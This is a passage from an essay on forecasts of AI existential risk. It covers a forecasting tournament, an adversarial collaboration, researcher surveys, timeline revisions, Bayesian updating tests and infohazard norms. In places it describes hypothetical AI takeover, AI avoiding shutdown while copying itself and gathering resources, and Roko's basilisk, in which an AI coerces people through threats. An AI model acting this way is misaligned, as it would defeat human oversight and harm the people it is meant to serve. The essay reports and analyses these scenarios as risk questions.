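Both samples may be unrepresentative, though it's hard to say in which direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were plainly wrong about these risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed out because they thought they had more urgent things to do. On the other hand, 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about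 AI risk is common.

### Four months of argument

In their first, private forecasts, AI experts gave a median probability of 6% for extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5%. The final medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters' median had also fallen, moving further from the experts' original forecast.

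Karger doesn't put much weight on the convergence that did occur. Participants had been talking to one another and following the same news, so their revisions weren't independent, and a standard significance test would overstate the strength of the result. The commenter who proposed the personality test also gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the experts who left were more worried than those who stayed, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

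Some exchanges were unproductive. An expert would cite Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. In more useful exchanges, someone would point out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate would revise a forecast.

Participants who commented later blamed the format for much of the trouble with the discussions. One often waited over a week for replies, had forgotten the details by then, and never felt connected to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The lack of persuasion is thus partly a result of using long comment threads, and a better-designed discussion might have persuaded more people.

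### Motivated reasoning and other explanations

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement in forecasts. They say it would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities strictly according to the evidence, but less so if they were people of limited rationality who looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they risked less embarrassment.

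Forecasters who believed strongly in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Motivated reasoning would predict both. People reasoning this way search for and weigh evidence in a way that protects a conclusion they already favour. Someone who predicts that an AI will pass a certain test by 2024 may look foolish that year, but nobody will hold a forecaster to account in 2100. And a person who has mostly collected evidence for one side will find the case compelling and expect others to as well.

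However, people can agree about the next few years and disagree about the end of the century without being biased. Suppose two people both see a 90% chance that AI will surpass humans by 2100. One thinks such an AI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction, and the other thinks 0.4%. Their estimates of extinction through such an AI are 9% and 0.36%, yet they could give the same answer to every question about AI progress before then. Karger says in the interview that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start, so people who expect very different futures may make similar short-run forecasts.

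Proponents could also have overestimated others' concern because of the people they spent time with. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on the forum LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people thought recent AI advances were hype. He could have made this mistake about other people's beliefs without wanting to reach a particular conclusion.

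People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates themselves. The five experts in the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. This is weak evidence against the higher figure because it comes from only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts together. Most of the forecasts people had to predict were low, so those who expected others to think as they did would have scored better if their own estimates were low.

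Motivated reasoning could affect the superforecasters as well. They were no more likely than the experts to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100, and people known for sober predictions may not want to be seen taking talk of human extinction seriously. The findings about extreme forecasts and misjudged opinions concern the strongest proponents of AI risk, but the superforecasters also hardly changed their forecasts, so both groups showed the stubbornness that Karger and colleagues set out to explain.

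Forecasters who keep disagreeing aren't always irrational either. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational Bayesian agents cannot disagree if they start with identical probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. The paper calls the assumption of identical starting probabilities problematic. A forecaster who starts by assuming that the world rarely changes fast and one who starts by assuming that more intelligent species usually displace less intelligent ones can both reason carefully about the same arguments and still reach very different estimates.

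### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened. The MATH benchmark consists of competition math problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

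| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the experts in 2030. These errors count seriously against the idea that cautious generalists judge AI more accurately than specialists who are too close to it. But they should count as fewer than four independent failures, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four results.

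In climate technology, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their AI forecasts were more accurate, but that may partly reflect a general optimism about their own technologies.

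Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Individual forecasters from either group also failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

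The correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk was close to zero. This supports neither the claim that only poor forecasters worry about AI nor the claim that the superforecasters' record proves 0.38% is about right. It also doesn't refute the motivated-reasoning explanation, which holds that people reason more carefully when they expect to find out whether they were right. If so, a strong proponent of AI risk could forecast next year's benchmarks well and still exaggerate the danger in 2100.

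The test was also weak from the start. Karger had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third and found little difference between their short-run forecasts. When two groups make nearly the same forecasts, the results can't show which group is better at forecasting.

Superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress could still explain their low estimates of extinction. A survey after the tournament helps show how much it explains. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy to a comparable extent, had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who responded, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. (The survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.) The experts'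 median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption, and still six times as high with it. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what such AI would do, or how soon it would do it.

With the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, much closer in relative terms.

### Eight weeks with the strongest disagreements

One objection to the tournament is that its participants had too little time to understand one another. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, suspected that many had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough.

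The institute therefore held an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "skeptical" and 11 "concerned" participants spent April and May 2023 examining whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all given extinction from AI a probability below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

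The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they tried to summarise each other's views. By the end, both groups could explain the other side's main arguments well.

The two groups still disagreed almost as much as before. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said their reason was how governments and the public had responded to recent AI advances. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which changes the expected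 outcome but not necessarily the level of worry.

Such stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, which the two sides of the AI debate can't do for extinction.

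### What explained the gap

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

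This is because the two sides would react to different answers. According to Karger, the skeptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. On average, then, they could expect the question to move their estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The concerned participants would mainly be reassured if years passed without such a finding.

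This doesn't necessarily mean the skeptics had closed minds. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will be at 1% or above in 2030. This limit applies whether the low estimate comes from good judgment or from denial.

The two sides' estimates were much closer when the questions covered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. For the next 1,000 years, the median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Skeptics also expected AI to become powerful, giving a 90% chance that it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 88%.

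The skeptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The skeptics thought an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do this, and many tasks would still require people. They expected society to respond better to the dangers than the concerned group did, and thought it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone.

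The skeptics' answers are reasonably consistent with each other. A 30% risk spread evenly over 1,000 years would be 2% to 3% by 2100, and they gave a 1% chance to AI killing more than 60% of humanity by then and a smaller chance to an existential catastrophe. The concerned group put the chance of those deaths at 32%, so the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive. Their agreement on the 1,000-year question is limited evidence of shared views, because the question covered outcomes much milder than extinction, and two people could reach similar totals while fearing different things.

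More general differences lay behind these. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from the extinction of large animals after humans reached their continents, and they were more willing to accept the conclusions of such arguments. Neither starting point is itself a distortion, but either could become one if a person adopted it because it led to a comfortable conclusion or because their friends took it for granted.

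One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change mostly as a sign of important new evidence, and less as pressure to conform, but could not separate the two. People who rely on their peers this way can stay wrong for years if everyone waits for the others to change their minds first.

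### How far the known errors reach

The final medians of 0.12% and 20% differ by a factor of more than 160, so at least one is far from the probability that the evidence supports. The tournament found that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress and that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how much others shared their fears.

Correcting both would leave most of the disagreement. Superforecasters who assumed that general AI would arrive by 2070 still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. On the other side, a woman might put the risk at 20%, giving a quarter of the weight in that figure to other forecasters who she believes put it at 10%. If she learns that they put it at 1%, her estimate should fall by a quarter of nine points, to about 18%.

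The remaining disagreement is mostly about how AI more capable than people would behave and how well societies would cope. The tournament could not score opinions about that, and neither project measured dread or denial, so the results can't show whether such feelings influenced those opinions. The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, it will be further evidence that superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would develop, but they could still be right that it is unlikely to kill everyone.

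## How researchers' forecasts have moved over time

Participants in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their estimates during months of argument. Researchers have changed their forecasts much more over several years, as AI has improved. They have most changed their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, while their probabilities of catastrophe have moved far less in surveys.

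### Repeated surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares the results from 2016, 2022 and 2023.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
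| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" long-run effect | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share who want safety research to have a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between the survey in summer 2022 and the next one in October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted wide publicity. If dramatic events push up estimates of catastrophe, the 2023 estimates should have been higher. The median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, but a rise of more than about 4 points is still unlikely. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" effect fell from 14% to 9%.

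Different people answered each time, so these figures can't show how many individuals changed their minds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a fourth survey in 2024, but its results don't seem to have appeared.

Researchers can logically expect AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2030 and an 80% chance that it arrives by 2100, and thinks it would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after arriving. The risk of catastrophe is then 2% by 2030 and 16% by 2100. If news of faster progress raises the chances of arrival to 50% and 90%, the risk by 2030 rises fivefold to 10%, while the risk by 2100 rises only to 18%.

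This person would need another reason to raise the risk by 2100 much further, such as having less time to make AI safe. If that raised the danger after arrival from 20% to 30%, the risk by 2100 would be 27%. Some people do seem to link earlier arrival with greater danger. Among the 59 people surveyed before the February 2026 summit, those who expected AI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

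### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people over time, so it can show how each person's forecasts change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

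The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's hardly moved, going from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts in the 2022 tournament, so it makes sense that they had more catching up to do. By spring 2026 they expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median date of 2047 against 2050. (Both dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely.)

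Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

The scale measures how large AI's effects will be, not whether they will be good. A panelist could choose Level 10 because AI might end poverty or humanity. The panel estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, but there don't seem to be matching forecasts from 2025, so its forecasts can't yet show whether estimates of risk rose along with expectations of AI's power.

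### What Paul Christiano said in 2023 and 2026

Paul Christiano is a useful case because he has given numerical forecasts for years. He helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center. In a spring 2023 interview, he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20%. He also said there was "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023).

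*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out his more detailed estimates, which help explain the spread. He gave a 22% chance of takeover: 15% by AI that humans build and 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 9 of the 20 points from causes other than takeover, such as war. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some way at 46%.

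In November 2026, Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto. He began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

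A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. He put the chance of takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to act, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

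The 22% had no deadline, so these numbers could be consistent with it, even though they sound far worse. A 10% risk in the next year would leave 12 points for all later years. The 50% figure applies only if companies fail to act, so if Christiano thought there was a 40% chance of that, it would contribute 20 points. His dates have clearly moved a long way. His overall probability of takeover has probably risen too, but the published figures don't show by how much.

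Neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for whom the lectures are named, warned at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) calls both men's messages chilling. But a warning without a date or a probability can't be compared with what the same person says three years later.

In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed the estimates of several well-known people, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky, and put the average for people working on AI alignment at about 30%. The mean at the February 2026 summit was 34%. The groups and questions were different, so this is only a rough comparison for the field as a whole, but it gives little sign that alarm spread over those three years.

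### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates very little.

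The large revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

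Their biggest reason was a study by METR, the AI testing organisation. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that the combined benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was therefore 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

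Others changed their dates in the same month. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, now expected it by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast on 27 November, still had a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

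These are mostly changes in dates. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published at the same time as the study, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. Someone could accept all of METR's findings and expect superhuman AI much sooner without changing their opinion of what it would do.

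### A test for changing one's mind too much

A rational forecaster can make large revisions but can't predict their direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) built a statistical test on this principle in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*.

Movement here means the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. Uncertainty means p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50% and zero when the person is certain. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the question eventually gets an answer, uncertainty falls to zero, so the total expected movement is p(1 − p) at the starting value of p.

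Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

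The rule follows from a little algebra. When a person revises a probability from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The person knows p before the news arrives, and the average value of p′ must be p. The right-hand side therefore averages zero.

Now imagine that someone's p(doom) goes from 10% to 30%, back to 15% and then up to 40%. The movement is

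0.20² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

Uncertainty rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, a fall of −0.15. Movement exceeds the fall by 0.275, so this person has changed their mind a good deal and become less certain.

That doesn't prove irrationality, though it looks suspicious, because the rule is only about averages. A rational person who starts at 10% can have as much as a one-in-four chance of reaching 40% at some point, so some people will. Their expected total movement is at most 0.09, so the chance of a movement of 1.8 or more is at most 5% (0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09), and 0.125 is far below 1.8. The test also can't show that a particular person is stubborn, because someone who says 5% for ten years may not have seen any strong evidence.

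Good and bad luck should roughly cancel out across many forecasters and questions. Augenblick and Rabin analysed the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved unusually much on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit. Mood swings would also produce excess movement. If an alarming story takes someone from 10% to 30% and they drift back to 10% as the memory fades, their total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is 0.08, but they are no more certain than before.

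A panel on worst-case AI outcomes would need to cover many questions as well as many people. If 100 researchers all go from 10% to 20% after reading the same report, each has an excess of 0.08, but these are not 100 independent signs of bias, because everyone reacted to the same surprise. For anyone below 50%, every rise counts as excess movement under the formula and every fall as too little, so even a correct response to bad news looks like overreaction until enough news of other kinds balances it.

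The question must also stay the same. "Takeover within the next year" refers to a different year each time someone asks about it, so Christiano's 10% can't be compared directly with a figure he gives in 2027. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person could produce any sequence of expected values for a quantity, however erratic, if the possible values are spread widely enough. A forecaster's expected arrival dates could therefore change erratically without being irrational. But a series of probabilities that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2030 would be testable.

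Nobody seems to have run the test on estimates of AI catastrophe. Each AI Impacts survey had different respondents, and the expert panel has published only one comparison with its first wave.

### Measured progress and memorable events

Without such a test, the timing and pattern of revisions are the best clues to their causes. ChatGPT's release was a memorable event, and researchers moved their forecasts earlier soon afterwards. On average, they moved 32 specific tasks, such as building a payment website or folding laundry, only one year earlier, but they cut the expected wait for machines that can do every task from about 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation from 142 years to 93.

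ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their opinion of its specific abilities, which would suggest an effect of salience. But a program that can attempt almost any written task is also evidence that AI is becoming more general, even if it brings laundry-folding robots no closer. The changes in forecasts look smaller when compared with the effect of wording. In 2023, asking researchers for the probability by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, produced a date 17 years later for machines that can do every task.

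The causes of the November 2026 revisions are better documented. Lifland and colleagues say they combined METR's estimate with several models, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano also cited METR, along with hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Patel also gave progress in mathematics as a major reason. These results were strong evidence as well as vivid, because in 2023 researchers had expected to wait 22 years for an even chance that AI could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal.

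The evidence from METR is less certain than the new dates may suggest. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true figure is near 1.1, progress has hardly accelerated, and much of the revision would be a mistake. METR thought that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the supporting details, so outsiders can't check them. Earlier measurements had shown slower progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Yet by November they calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

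When several people revise their forecasts because of one report, their revisions aren't independent pieces of evidence. Cotra (2026) also based her analysis in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* on METR's report. She thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments, and they published their own revision four days later.

Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger when he shared the new forecast. In the terrorism experiments, fear raised people's estimates and anger lowered them, so it isn't obvious how this mixture would affect a forecast. His feelings may also have resulted from the new dates rather than caused them.

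People may also react too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to a minor chatbot scandal and underreact to a real doubling in the speed of research. They could have changed their forecasts too much after METR's study if its measurement is weak evidence, or too little if it is strong.

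A long run of revisions in one direction would be a warning sign, but forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for artificial general intelligence from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, and many others have also come to expect it sooner. Between 2016 and 2022, however, researchers' forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later. The AI Futures Project, which subtitled its spring 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", lengthened its timelines after *AI 2027* before shortening them again.

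Some changes in forecasts are just noise. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster corrected an earlier comparison between their own dates and the project's. After thinking more carefully, they expected slightly longer timelines, and they admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### Why dramatic changes of mind get more attention

Most people who follow the subject learn about revised forecasts from the news, which covers an unrepresentative sample. News outlets are more likely to report that a famous forecaster now expects superintelligence several years sooner than that someone reconsidered the evidence and kept the same date. Of the 264 panelists who forecast AI's impact twice, about 40 moved up by more than one level, about 29 moved down by more than one level, and about 195 moved by one level or less. A journalist who interviewed only the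 40 could accurately report that these experts now expect far more from AI, but readers would get a badly distorted view of the whole panel.

Reports can also exaggerate a forecaster's change of mind by overstating what they believed before. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project had to explain in January 2026 that it had never been confident that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2027. Other reports overstate the new belief. The subheading of Wells's article has Christiano saying that AI will "probably kill most of us", but in the opening statement Wells quotes, Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die if AI took over.

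Selective attention can also make researchers seem calmer than they are. After months without an AI scare, the most interesting story may be about a prominent person who has become less worried, and readers could conclude that the whole field has too. The expert panel avoids this problem because the institute chose its members before anyone knew who would change their minds, and the results include those who don't.

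## Taboos and infohazard norms

News coverage gives readers an unrepresentative sample of forecasts. Many arguments and estimates also never reach journalists because the people who have them keep quiet. They may find the subject indecent or think that publishing would be dangerous.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues information hazards, or infohazards, which are risks that arise when true information spreads and either causes harm or helps someone cause it. Some come from technical data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A general idea can also be hazardous, because a physicist who learns that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the details. Even publicly available facts may become more dangerous when people draw attention to them. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker can learn which to try first from a public debate about the worst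 vulnerabilities.

Information can also harm the person who receives it. Bad news causes distress, and a vivid description can set off mental processes that a dry account of the same facts would not. Bostrom adds that true information can lead biased people further from the truth, for example through anchoring. Leaving a gruesome scenario out of a questionnaire may therefore make the answers more accurate.

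Some AI safety researchers follow informal rules about what not to publish, which they call infohazard norms. These norms are based on the expected consequences of publishing, unlike taboos, which come from a feeling that a subject is offensive or shameful. When researchers don't discuss a subject, outsiders often can't tell whether the reason is an infohazard norm or a taboo.

### Statistics that people refuse to use

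In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) ran five experiments on thoughts that people consider forbidden. One concerned base rates, the general statistics a forecaster would normally start from. The researchers told 199 students about an insurance executive deciding where to sell home insurance. Each year, fire or burglary damaged 10% of the houses in three towns and less than 1% in three others. Some students also learned that 85% of the people in the high-risk towns were Black.

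Students with liberal views on race were the most opposed to using the statistics once race was involved. On a nine-point scale of agreement that the executive should charge the same price everywhere, they averaged 6.6, and the next highest group averaged 4.9. They were more likely than others to say that using the statistics would be wrong whether or not the statistics were true, but no more likely to say that the statistics were false.

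In another experiment, participants set a price for a homeowner in a high-risk area. The company needed $1,000 to make a fair profit there, or $430 if it charged every area the same. After naming a price, some participants learned that most residents of the area were Black. Of the 52 liberals among them, 27 then lowered their price, compared with 2 of the 48 conservatives. The average price fell by $190 among liberals and by $22 among everyone else.

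A person can think it unfair to charge a poor neighbourhood more without misjudging its fire risk. These two experiments therefore show people declining to act on a risk estimate rather than getting it wrong. A similar reluctance could keep an AI researcher from stating a probability of extinction that they privately accept.

An experiment on religion came closer to showing an effect on belief. Some students judged claims about how the life of Jesus could have gone differently, for example that he would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary. On a nine-point scale of resistance to such claims, Christian fundamentalists averaged 7.4, compared with 5.4 for people with moderate fundamentalism scores. Fundamentalists were not especially resistant to the same reasoning about ordinary people. But someone who believes God planned these events has a consistent reason to think they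 could not easily have happened otherwise, so this isn't clear evidence of distortion either.

People may also avoid working out a number because others would think less of them for trying. Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could pay for a boy's liver transplant or spend the $1 million on other needs. Even when he saved the boy, readers' outrage averaged 3.4 on a seven-point scale if he had deliberated for a long time and 1.5 if he had decided quickly. Governments face a similar trade-off between the economic benefits of AI and a probability of extinction. An official who carefully calculated that trade-off might attract more criticism than one who refused to consider it.

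### Roko's basilisk

The best-known infohazard case in AI began in July 2010, when a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. People named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because reading the argument supposedly put the reader in danger. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* gives a detailed history.

Roko imagined a powerful, benevolent AI that would want to have been created as early as possible. It could not change the past, but Yudkowsky had developed a decision theory in which agents who can predict each other's reasoning treat their choices as linked. For example, two copies of the same program can cooperate even when each would gain by betraying the other. Roko argued that the theory also made a kind of blackmail possible. If people today could predict that the AI would punish anyone who knew about existential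 risks but didn't give all their spare money to reduce them, that prediction would put pressure on them before the AI existed. The AI would particularly target people who had thought about the argument, because they had the best chance of predicting what it would do.

Roko meant this as a reason never to build such an AI, and other users generally rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, it gains nothing by spending resources to punish people for past decisions. It would do better if people believed the threat but it never carried it out. The threat also depends on people predicting a future AI in far more detail than anyone can. A sensible person could also adopt a policy of ignoring blackmail.

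Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject. He wrote at the time that he wanted to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail and to prevent nightmares, which Roko said one person at the Singularity Institute had already had. He later explained that he had considered Roko's version obviously wrong but thought some variant might be dangerous. In his view, experts shouldn't even explain why a supposed infohazard fails, in case someone finds a way to make it work.

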